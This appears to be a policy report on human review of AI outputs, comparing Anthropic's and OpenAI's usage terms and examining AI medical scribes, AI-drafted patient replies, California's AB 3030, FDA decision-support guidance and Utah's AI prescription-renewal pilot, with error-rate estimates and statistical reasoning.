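| Pay a supplier's invoice | Outside the listed areas | Unclear: a transaction, but perhaps not a high-stakes one |
| Summarise documents for a lawyer | No review required | No review required |
| Draft a court claim for a client to file | Qualified review before the client gets it | A licensed professional if the advice requires one; human review if the AI files it |
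| Rank job applicants | Qualified review before the ranking affects who advances | Human review if the ranking eliminates anyone automatically |
| Send a rejection that a recruiter has decided on | No review required | Probably allowed, since a person has decided |

A taxpayer who reads her own return before the AI submits it may satisfy OpenAI's requirement for human review, but she would satisfy Anthropic's only if she had the training or experience to evaluate a return.

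The requirements are less clear for people who ask a chatbot about their own taxes or symptoms. Anthropic applies its requirements to "anyone" who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, and it lists advising individuals on their own taxes as one. Under a literal reading, a woman who asks Claude which expenses she can deduct would have to find a qualified person to review the answer before she sees it. Anthropic almost certainly doesn't intend this. OpenAI's clause on professional advice avoids the problem because it covers only tools that advise *others*.

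OpenAI's terms probably allow customers to rank job applicants by qualifications, but ranking them by inferred personality is much riskier. The terms prohibit evaluating or classifying individuals by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data", and the ban includes profiling. The same policy allows high-stakes actions in employment with human review, which suggests that the ban doesn't cover every ranking of applicants. If "profiling" had the meaning it has in European law, all such rankings would be forbidden, however carefully a recruiter reviewed them.

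It is unclear under Anthropic's terms whether a person must approve each dose change when Claude controls a device. The medical rule requires a qualified person to review a dose change before it is made. Separate rules cover hardware that acts without human approval, including devices that give or adjust a drug. Under those rules, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and the device must enforce safe limits independently of the model. An infusion pump that adjusts its own dose seems to fall under both sets of rules. If both apply in full, the pump must wait for approval before every change, which would leave little reason to have rules for dosing without approval.

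Neither developer says how much time a review must take or how many errors the reviewer should catch. On thoroughness, Anthropic's policy requires only that the person review "meaningfully", and the recruitment officer with 18 seconds per applicant would have trouble showing that she does.

### Enforcement

Anthropic says its safeguards team monitors use of its products and can warn customers or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, notes that the company could previously act if it "learned" of a violation, but now needs only to "suspect" one. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and lets customers appeal. It used to vet applications before launch, but its changelog shows that it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022 and dropped compulsory registration the next month. Since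 then it has relied on automated and manual monitoring.

Monitoring works best when the violation is visible in what customers ask the model to do. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic removed an account and banned the organisation behind about 70 websites that posed as independent local news outlets and had published at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic could find evidence of this because the articles had passed through Claude. Skipped human review is harder to detect because it happens outside the model. For example, Anthropic may see Claude recommend a dose, but it will not usually see whether a doctor checked it unless the customer keeps records and shares them. The policy does not require customers to submit such records.

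Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) warns that a business with a customer-facing chatbot may also face enforcement over what its users do, and advises such businesses to check their own terms. The law firm doubts that a private contract is enough and asks whether governments need to regulate and enforce instead.

### Do the terms mainly shift liability?

Critics can argue that these terms protect the developer more than the patient or applicant. The developer sells a model that will propose a dose or draft a claim, and the contract makes someone else responsible for the result. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the usage policy part of the contract that individual users accept by using the service. If a customer skips the review and someone is harmed, the developer can point to the breach of contract. If a reviewer misses the error, she "remains responsible" under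 Anthropic's wording. Ben Green made a similar complaint about vendors of government algorithms, who can blame the human overseer for a flawed tool.

OpenAI's 2025 policy rewrite drew this kind of suspicion from FindLaw, a legal information site, which wrote that the update suggested the company's products could offer "a figurative nudge and a wink" with their answers. After social media posts claimed that ChatGPT would no longer discuss health or law, OpenAI executives said that the model's behaviour had not changed, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite*. The terms assigned responsibility for tailored advice to professionals without changing how ChatGPT answered.

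There is a reasonable case for putting these duties on customers. A hospital knows the patient, employs the doctor and decides how much time the doctor has, and the developer controls none of this. The terms also apply in countries with no law on the subject, and in Europe they apply now, more than a year before the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses take effect. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* notes that both companies' policies align closely with state laws such as the one in Illinois, which prohibits AI therapy unless a licensed professional delivers the service.

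A contract between a developer and a hospital doesn't normally remove the rights of a patient who never agreed to it, so the shift in liability is less complete than critics may fear. The bigger weakness is that a developer can require a qualified reviewer at almost no cost, but has little commercial reason to check whether the customer employs one. The developer could make the requirement more credible by asking high-risk customers for review logs or the results of tests with planted errors, which would provide evidence of human review before something went wrong.

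## Clinical notes, chart summaries and replies to patients

Doctors now use AI to draft visit notes, summaries of patients' earlier records, and replies to questions patients send between visits. A clinician is supposed to check each draft. AI developers don't tell customers how many errors a reviewer should catch, but medical researchers have started to measure how many errors the drafts contain and how many doctors miss.

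### From the recording to the signature

An *ambient scribe* is software that records a visit and drafts the clinical note. The doctor starts the recording, speech recognition transcribes it, and a language model arranges the content under the usual headings, such as history, examination, assessment and plan. The doctor then edits the draft and signs it. Signing is the execution step because it makes the draft the official record of the visit, which other clinicians and billing staff rely on.

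The scribe therefore only drafts the note, but errors can enter at every stage before the doctor signs it. The speech recognition may get a drug's name wrong, and the language model may drop a symptom or fill a gap with something plausible. A doctor who doesn't replay the recording has to check the draft against memory, perhaps after seeing several other patients.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. The doctors noticed omissions in 18% of these drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and details from the visit that the AI had misattributed or wrongly included in 9.3%. About two-thirds of the rated drafts had no faults that worried them.

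The doctors also scored each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. In 19 drafts (5.3%), at least one error scored 4 or 5. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. Another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, and a third left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

These doctors had volunteered for the pilot and rated notes of their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards. That helped them remember what had happened, but they could not report errors they overlooked, so the true share of drafts with a serious error could be higher than the 5.3% in which they noticed one. The pilot is also more than two years old, so current scribes may do better.

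Editing data give only a rough idea of how carefully the doctors checked the notes. In the 960 notes with usable data, they changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes untouched. An untouched note may have been correct. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. Personal style probably explains some of this range, but it would be surprising if all the doctors read equally closely.

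### One note in three, by one standard

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found a higher error rate. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. The consultations included British recordings of real doctors with actors playing patients, American visits from a research collection, and scenarios the researchers wrote. No real patients took part, and no doctor edited the notes.

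The researchers used AI models to find the errors. One model searched every note twelve times, looking for a different kind of mistake in each of the first eleven searches and for any others in the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to check. Two models from different developers then compared each of these with the transcript and were told to reject it if they reasonably could. A third model settled disagreements. After these checks, 618 findings remained, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one.

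Some AI scribes recorded what patients said on the telephone as physical examination findings. In one call, the doctor said that an examination was impossible, but the note described the patient's rash as if the doctor had seen it. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. Another scribe replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.

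The scribes had no access to patient records, so they sometimes invented names, sexes and dates that a hospital's system would normally supply. Excluding those two types of error, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%. The figure also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the British recordings and 13.5% for the smallest group of written scenarios.

The standard for what counts as an error matters far more. When Fox and colleagues told the same model to be lenient instead of strict, the share of possible errors it confirmed in a sample rose from 9.3% to 79%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. The "one note in three" figure therefore reflects one strict definition of an error, and a hospital can compare it with a vendor's error rate only if both use the same definition.

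Most of the 618 findings are probably real. A doctor among the authors upheld 20 of a sample of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But both clinicians also accepted all 13 rejected findings that the researchers had mixed in as a check. Either the strict standard excluded many genuine errors, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a suspected error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from these samples. The lead author's contact address is at Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. However, the researchers tested none of their own products and released their prompts and findings.

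Notes written by doctors contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite an AI scribe vendor's comparison in which reviewers found invented information in 31% of the AI's notes and 20% of the notes doctors wrote for the same visits. The result deserves some suspicion because the vendor was studying its own product, but the comparison is useful because doctors without a scribe are often tired and writing from memory.

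### Are people better at writing notes?

Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans, compared notes written by AI scribe tools with notes written by clinicians. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), Ashok Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 tools and 18 clinicians, including doctors, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes on ten qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, without knowing who or what had written them.

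The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. The gap was especially large for a visit about acute low back pain, for which The Hospitalist reports scores of 43.8 out of 50 for people and 20.3 for AI. Some recordings were hard to follow. According to NEJM Clinician, two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another both speakers wore masks.

A small trial in an outpatient clinic had the opposite result. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026) compared 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same appointment. The AI's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The AI's notes scored higher on thoroughness and organisation and slightly lower on accuracy.

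One possible explanation is that the VHA's clinicians were writing for a study, whereas clinicians in an ordinary clinic write quickly between appointments. The scoring method is also questionable. Both teams used versions of the same questionnaire, and Fox and colleagues cite earlier research on emergency department notes in which two raters' scores barely correlated (0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The VHA result is still stronger because the study covered more tools and used more raters. However, it compared unedited drafts with finished human notes, so it shows why doctors need to edit the drafts but doesn't measure the quality of the notes they sign.

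Editing also takes time. Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, found that some clinicians spent enough time correcting their notes to offset the time they had saved. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026) describes a comparison of an AI scribe with human scribes over 710 visits. The AI's notes were similar in quality for adults but worse for children, and doctors spent more time on their notes when they used the AI.

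Hospitals cannot rely on doctors to report the errors they find. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined comments that doctors at a large American hospital system sent from within a scribe app. Across 50,123 visits, doctors wrote comments on only 467 notes (0.93%), and 415 of the 470 doctors never wrote one. The largest group of safety-related comments, 18.5%, concerned medication errors. The comments show what kinds of error occur in live use, but the researchers warn against treating them as an error rate because doctors often correct a note without telling anyone.

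### Summaries have no signature

A chart summary condenses a patient's earlier notes, test results and prescriptions so that a clinician can prepare for a visit quickly. Software collects the records and a language model writes the summary. Nobody signs it, but it takes effect when the clinician reads it, because it influences what she asks about and which older documents she opens.

A chart summary is hard to place among the three roles. The treating doctor still makes every decision about the patient, which suggests a draft-only role, but the AI chooses what she sees first without anyone's approval, and for that choice it has a bounded automatic role. A hospital that lists its AI systems by asking who signs the output could easily omit summaries.

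Omissions are the main difficulty. A doctor may find an invented diagnosis odd and look it up, but nothing on the screen would make her suspect that the AI had left out a drug reaction from six years ago. Links from each statement to its source help her check what is in the summary, but they don't show her what is missing.

Automated checks have a similar weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays. This result is encouraging, but it covers only statements that are present. The title of their companion paper on missing information, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, describes the remaining problem. A hospital could test its summaries by choosing records with known important facts and counting how many the AI leaves out.

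An error can also pass from one document to the next. In their letter *AI Scribe Safety*, the radiologists Sorin and Klang (2026) argue that researchers should keep tracking errors after a note is signed, because other people and AI systems copy, summarise and reuse it. For example, if the patient who was wrongly told to start aspirin had a doctor who signed that draft, a later summary might have listed aspirin among her treatments. If she then wrote to ask whether she could take ibuprofen, the AI might have drafted its answer from the same note. A doctor who checked that answer against the record would have found no discrepancy, because the record contained the same error.

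### Replies that doctors mostly don't use

Patients in many American health systems can write to their doctors through an online portal, and the number of messages rose sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system at Stanford that drafted replies. One model sorted each message into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. GPT-4 then wrote a reply from the message, some details in the record and the last clinic note. The clinician could choose "start with draft" or "start blank reply", edit the text and send it.

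Sending the reply is the execution step. The buttons are sensibly designed because the clinician has to decide whether to use the draft at all, which takes slightly more thought than approving a reply that is ready to send.

In 2023, 162 Stanford clinicians tried the system for five weeks and used an average of 20% of its draft replies. They did not spend less time replying than before. They reported a lower mental workload and less exhaustion, but fewer than half of them completed both surveys, and the study had no comparison group.

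Other American pilots had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 studies of AI replies. In one, clinicians used 12% of about 21,000 drafts, and in another the rate rose from 17.5% to 35.8% after nurses joined. In a third, clinicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and sent longer replies, but took just as long to write them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which covered 35 studies, also found that clinicians rarely used the drafts in live pilots, nearly always edited those they did use, and did not consistently save time.

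At a New York health system, 75 professionals used 19.4% of their AI-drafted replies to patients, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Better instructions to the model raised the share from 12% to 20%. But the model drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had many drafts to look at for no benefit.

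Some AI drafts are not good enough to use. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how its researchers compared AI replies with doctors' own, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". The drafts often missed the clinical context and could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

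### Two-thirds of the errors got through

A 2025 simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues is the clearest test of whether doctors catch errors in these replies. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the doctors removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

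On average, the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four, and only one doctor corrected them all. The other 19 each "sent" at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Even so, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe.

This is consistent with automation bias, but the study had no group of doctors who answered without AI, so it does not show how many mistakes the doctors would have made on their own. The patients were also fictional, so the doctors had no prior knowledge of them. In an ordinary clinic, a doctor may remember that a patient stopped taking a drug last month, but may also read less carefully than a study participant because other patients are waiting.

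The miss rate could be higher in practice if errors are rarer than in the simulation, where more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. Doctors who see a serious error only once in every twenty or thirty drafts may become less watchful. With only 20 doctors and four faulty drafts, 66.6% is a rough estimate, but even a much lower miss rate would be worrying in a system that depends on the doctor's review.

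### From error rates to numbers of patients

A hospital can estimate how many serious errors remain after review by multiplying the number of drafts it uses by the share with such an error and the share of errors that reviewers miss. For the pilot at Davis, this gives 7,545 × 5.3% × 66.6%, or about 270 signed notes with a serious error in two months.

That figure assumes that the doctors at Davis, who had attended the visits themselves, missed errors at the same rate as doctors answering messages from strangers. It also assumes that 5.3% is the full rate of serious errors, although the Davis doctors could only report those they noticed. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

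| Assumption | Signed notes with a serious error, out of 7,545 |
|---|---|
| Doctors noticed every serious error when rating drafts, and miss 20% in ordinary work | about 80 |
| Doctors noticed every serious error when rating drafts, and miss 66.6% in ordinary work | about 270 |
| Doctors missed 66.6% both when rating drafts and in ordinary work | about 800 |

The 20% in the first row is an illustration, since none of these studies measured how many errors doctors miss in notes of their own visits. If the doctors noticed only a third of the serious errors, as in the last row, the true rate in the drafts would be about 16%. That is probably too pessimistic, because doctors filling in a questionnaire about errors are likely to look harder than usual.

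The same calculation for replies needs an error rate from another setting. In a study described by Hu and colleagues, cancer doctors judged that about 7% of GPT-4's answers to 100 invented patient messages carried a risk of severe harm or death. Stanford's clinicians used about 1,400 drafts in five weeks. If the same rates applied to those drafts, 7% × 66.6% × 1,400 would give about 65 dangerous replies. If the clinicians had used all 9,621 available drafts, the number would have been about 450.

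The true number at Stanford was probably lower than 65, because messages about cancer treatment are riskier than most and clinicians presumably rejected many of the worst drafts. Low use of the drafts may disappoint the vendor, but it also protects patients. A hospital that pressed its staff to use more of them could send more harmful replies even if the model and the reviewers stayed the same.

These figures estimate how many errors get past reviewers, not how many patients are injured. A pharmacist may question a wrong dose, another doctor may correct the record, or the patient may ignore the advice. The estimates are still useful for comparing safeguards. Halving the error rate reduces the total as much as halving the miss rate, but a hospital can measure the miss rate only by testing its reviewers with planted errors.

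### California's disclaimer, and when it disappears

California's AB 3030 applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a human (California Legislature, *AB-3030 Health care services*, 2024). The law took effect on 1 January 2025 (ArentFox Schiff, *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*).

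Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* (2024). The state's medical boards can discipline doctors who break the rules.

AB 3030 does not itself require anyone to review a message. A clinic can let AI answer a clinical question automatically if the reply includes the disclaimer and contact details, although other laws may limit what the AI can advise. If a doctor reads the reply first, the clinic does not have to tell the patient that AI wrote it. Many clinics would rather not put a disclaimer on their replies, so the law gives them a reason to have doctors review messages.

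The exemption makes sense if review removes most errors, which it did not do in Biro's simulation. The doctors could read every draft, and a real clinic could have sent the same faulty replies without a disclaimer by recording that a doctor had reviewed them. Patients would have had less reason to question those replies than unreviewed ones that carried a warning.

The exemption has some merit, because a doctor who reviews a reply takes responsibility for it, and patients may soon stop reading a warning that appears on every message. Hu and colleagues describe a survey of 1,455 people who preferred AI-written replies to human ones but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was involved. Still, a short sentence such as "AI helped to draft this reply, and your doctor reviewed it" would be accurate and easy to add. Anthropic's terms have no such exemption, so a Californian clinic that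 uses Claude for individual medical advice may have to disclose more to its patients under its contract than under AB 3030.

### Software whose reasons a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a related question when it decides which software to regulate as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exclusion, three of which appear in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026):

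- It does not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on the software.

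The fourth criterion separates advice a doctor can check from advice she has to take on trust. Suppose software recommends a higher dose of a blood pressure drug. The doctor can work out whether she agrees if it shows the patient's last three readings and kidney results, along with the guideline it applied, but if it shows only "increase dose: 87% confidence", she has nothing to review except the number.

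The 2026 guidance relaxes the 2022 version in some respects. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, it more explicitly permits software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA also removed most of the wording that automatically excluded software for urgent decisions. However, the National Law Review reports that the agency will consider how urgent a decision is, and how automated the software is, when judging whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. That change is sensible because a doctor making an urgent decision may not have time to read the software's explanation.

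AB 3030's exemption depends on what a provider did with a particular message, whereas the FDA's criterion depends on what the software is meant to let a provider do. Software can therefore meet the criterion even if busy doctors routinely accept its recommendations without reading the reasons. The FDA can assess a product's design before anyone uses it but can't easily watch every doctor who uses it, so this test may be the best it can do. A hospital still has to find out whether its own doctors read the explanations.

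It is less clear how the criteria apply to scribes. Dai and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether scribes even count as medical devices. A scribe that only records what the doctor said makes no recommendation, but one that adds a diagnosis or treatment the doctor never mentioned has, in effect, made one. The doctor may not notice the addition because it looks like part of her own note.

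### An AI that takes the history

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes g-AMIE (guardrailed AMIE), a Google system that questions patients by text chat about their symptoms and history but leaves medical decisions to a doctor. It must not give patients individual medical advice, such as a diagnosis or treatment. It prepares a case summary, a proposed diagnosis and a management plan, which a primary care doctor reviews later and can change before the patient receives any advice.

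The researchers tested g-AMIE with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. They compared it with two groups of clinicians under the same restriction, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and the other of primary care doctors. Evaluators who did not know whether g-AMIE or a clinician had handled a case judged that g-AMIE took better histories, wrote better summaries and proposed better diagnoses and plans. The final decisions after a doctor's review were also better with g-AMIE. Reviewing its cases took doctors less time than conducting whole consultations had taken in earlier research.

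The comparison somewhat favours the AI. Doctors don't normally take a history and then withhold their advice, and the researchers acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. Real patients may also be vaguer than actors or leave out something embarrassing.

In the terms used here, g-AMIE has a bounded automatic role when it questions the patient and a draft-only role when it proposes a plan. Because it withholds advice, it can't send a patient a wrong diagnosis on its own. However, reviewing the case is harder than signing a scribe's note because the doctor was not part of the conversation. She can compare the summary with the chat transcript, but if the AI never asked about chest pain, the transcript won't contain an answer. She would have to notice the missing question and contact the patient herself. Some systems go further and issue certain prescriptions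 without a doctor's prior approval.

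## Prescriptions issued by AI in Utah

Utah was the first American state to let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions, and since October 2026 it has also let one choose a first treatment for acne. At first, doctors approve every prescription. If the results are good enough, the state can let the AI send prescriptions to pharmacies without a doctor's approval, within set limits.

Utah allows AI to issue prescriptions through a *regulatory sandbox*, which suspends certain rules for one company for a limited time while officials study the results. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and authorized it to negotiate these agreements. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign, which for medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement lasts up to 12 months, and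 the office can extend it twice.

Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant and a network of doctors who see patients by video, runs the first medical pilot. It signed its agreement in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026. A prescription renewal costs the patient $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the public text of the contract. In it, the licensing division promises not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic follows its safety plan. The division also won't discipline a Doctronic doctor merely because her name is on a renewal the AI authorised. Federal law still applies, and injured patients can still sue.

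Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, even in the later phases, when the AI may act before any doctor has seen the request. The policy office says doctors approve each refill either directly or through the protocol they set for the AI, so a pharmacist can't tell from the name alone whether a doctor read the request.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

A patient first creates an account and proves her identity through an outside verification service. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches hers. If it can't, it refuses the request and gives her an address for technical support. Otherwise, it looks up her prescriptions through Surescripts, a network that supplies pharmacy dispensing records.

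The AI then asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it works and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests she should have had. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It escalates the case to a doctor if the answers conflict, the case is complex or something suggests a complication. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that an AI produced the renewal, can also refer the renewal to a doctor.

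Suppose a man asks to renew his blood pressure tablets. If another doctor halved his dose last month and he collected the new tablets, the pharmacy record shows the change and the case goes to a doctor. If the other doctor instead told him to stop taking the tablets, the record may not show this, and the AI will have this information only if he mentions it.

A full medical record would often reveal such a change. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the policy office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or else give the patient a free video appointment. It decided against a strict requirement, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these options and note the reason if they decline.

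The memo defends this choice by comparing the AI with ordinary practice. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills from a queue with little review of each one, and a pharmacist in Utah can give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. The office concedes that the comparison is "not a complete defense", because a pharmacist talks to the patient and may know them. It also accepts that a full record helps most with long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

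### Renewals only, from a list of about 190 drugs

The AI may not start a drug or change a dose. The list of about 190 common medicines excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

That last exclusion is narrower than it sounds. The list includes the diabetes drug metformin, although the office's own memo lists kidney tests as relevant to the drug. It also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. The office proposed that, before each renewal of these two drugs, the AI ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned operations, and send the case to a doctor if any answer is yes. It also wanted current laboratory results on file and a doctor's visit at about day 90.

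The state has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache tablets.

### Three phases, and 250 of what?

The agreement reduces human review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
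| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Published descriptions of the phases differ because of an amendment. The agreement sets the first threshold at 250 patients, while Dinsmore gives it as 250 renewals in each drug class. According to the policy office, each group of medicines now advances separately once it reaches 250 prescriptions, and only with the office's approval. The original list sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If those are the groups, doctors will have reviewed at least 2,250 renewals in advance by the time the last group moves on.

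The sources also disagree about phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that phase, and Dinsmore also describes sampling straight after the first 250. But the agreement requires doctors to review every phase-two renewal, and the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) likewise promises that a clinician will review each prescription soon after it is issued. The policy office's account of the amendment mentions no change to this requirement.

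Reviewing a decision afterwards protects a patient renewing a prescription more than it protects a rejected job applicant. A doctor who finds a mistake two days after a 90-day renewal can call the patient before he has taken most of the tablets, although two days may be too long for a drug that can cause bleeding.

The state used the term "autonomous AI" in its first announcement, but the pilot was still in phase one in August 2026, so a clinician had to authorise every renewal. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and the policy office must decide on any extension.

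The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before moving on, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark. The office therefore has wide discretion over what counts as good enough.

### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed those. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate. The doctors judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

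The table turns these percentages into counts, on the reading that the 97% refers to recommended renewals.

| Outcome | Out of 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first doctor agrees | about 66 |
| AI recommends renewal, only the second doctor agrees | about 4 |
| AI recommends renewal, neither doctor agrees | about 2 |
| AI escalates, doctor agrees | about 19 |
| AI escalates, doctor finds it overly cautious | about 9 |

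These are good results for a new system, but the 97% agreement rate is biased in its favor. A second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had not agreed with the system, so the second review could only raise the rate. If second doctors had also checked the 66 renewals that the first doctors approved, they might have questioned some.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal using the information the AI had gathered, so they could miss anything it had failed to ask about. Fierce Healthcare also cautions that the sample was small. By August the state had begun an independent review, which matters more than a few more months of company data.

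After about three months, the policy office wrote on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement between the AI and a doctor as no worse than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office considered harm to ordinary users unlikely. State officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for Utah's medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

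Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. That might spare about nine patients in 100 an unnecessary wait. The policy office welcomed the system's caution and said it was not rushing to reduce that caution. Tuning would weaken the evidence already collected, because the system would approve some kinds of requests that the earlier reviews never tested.

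### What a run of clean cases can show

Suppose doctors check *n* renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high error rate would make such a run very unlikely, so the run gives an upper limit on the rate. By the usual convention, the limit is the value of *p* at which the chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

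The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Cases without a serious error | The true rate could still be as high as | Serious errors in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |

The true rate may be far below these limits, or even zero. But 250 clean cases are too few to distinguish a very safe system from one that makes a serious error in 1 of every 100 renewals. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean cases.

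The rule also works only if reviewers notice every serious error. In a simulation with AI-drafted replies to patients, doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. If reviewers of renewals missed as many, finding no serious errors in 250 cases would rule out only a serious-error rate above about 3.6%. An absence of injuries in phase one is even weaker evidence about the AI on its own, because a doctor had the chance to stop each bad renewal.

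The cases must also resemble the ones that follow. Counting cases separately for each drug group helps, since 250 renewals of allergy tablets are no evidence about blood thinners. But Doctronic's original list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban. If that class were one group and 230 of its first 250 renewals were for aspirin, only 20 would be for the other drugs. Even if those 20 contained no errors, the true error rate for those drugs could still be roughly 15%. The office could avoid this by setting a minimum number of cases for each of the riskier drugs.

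Sampling in phase three is a weak way to find rare errors. If the AI issued 1,000 renewals and made one serious error each month, a 10% sample would have a one-in-ten chance of including that month's error, so reviewers would take ten months on average to see one. Complaints and reports from pharmacists may reveal a problem sooner.

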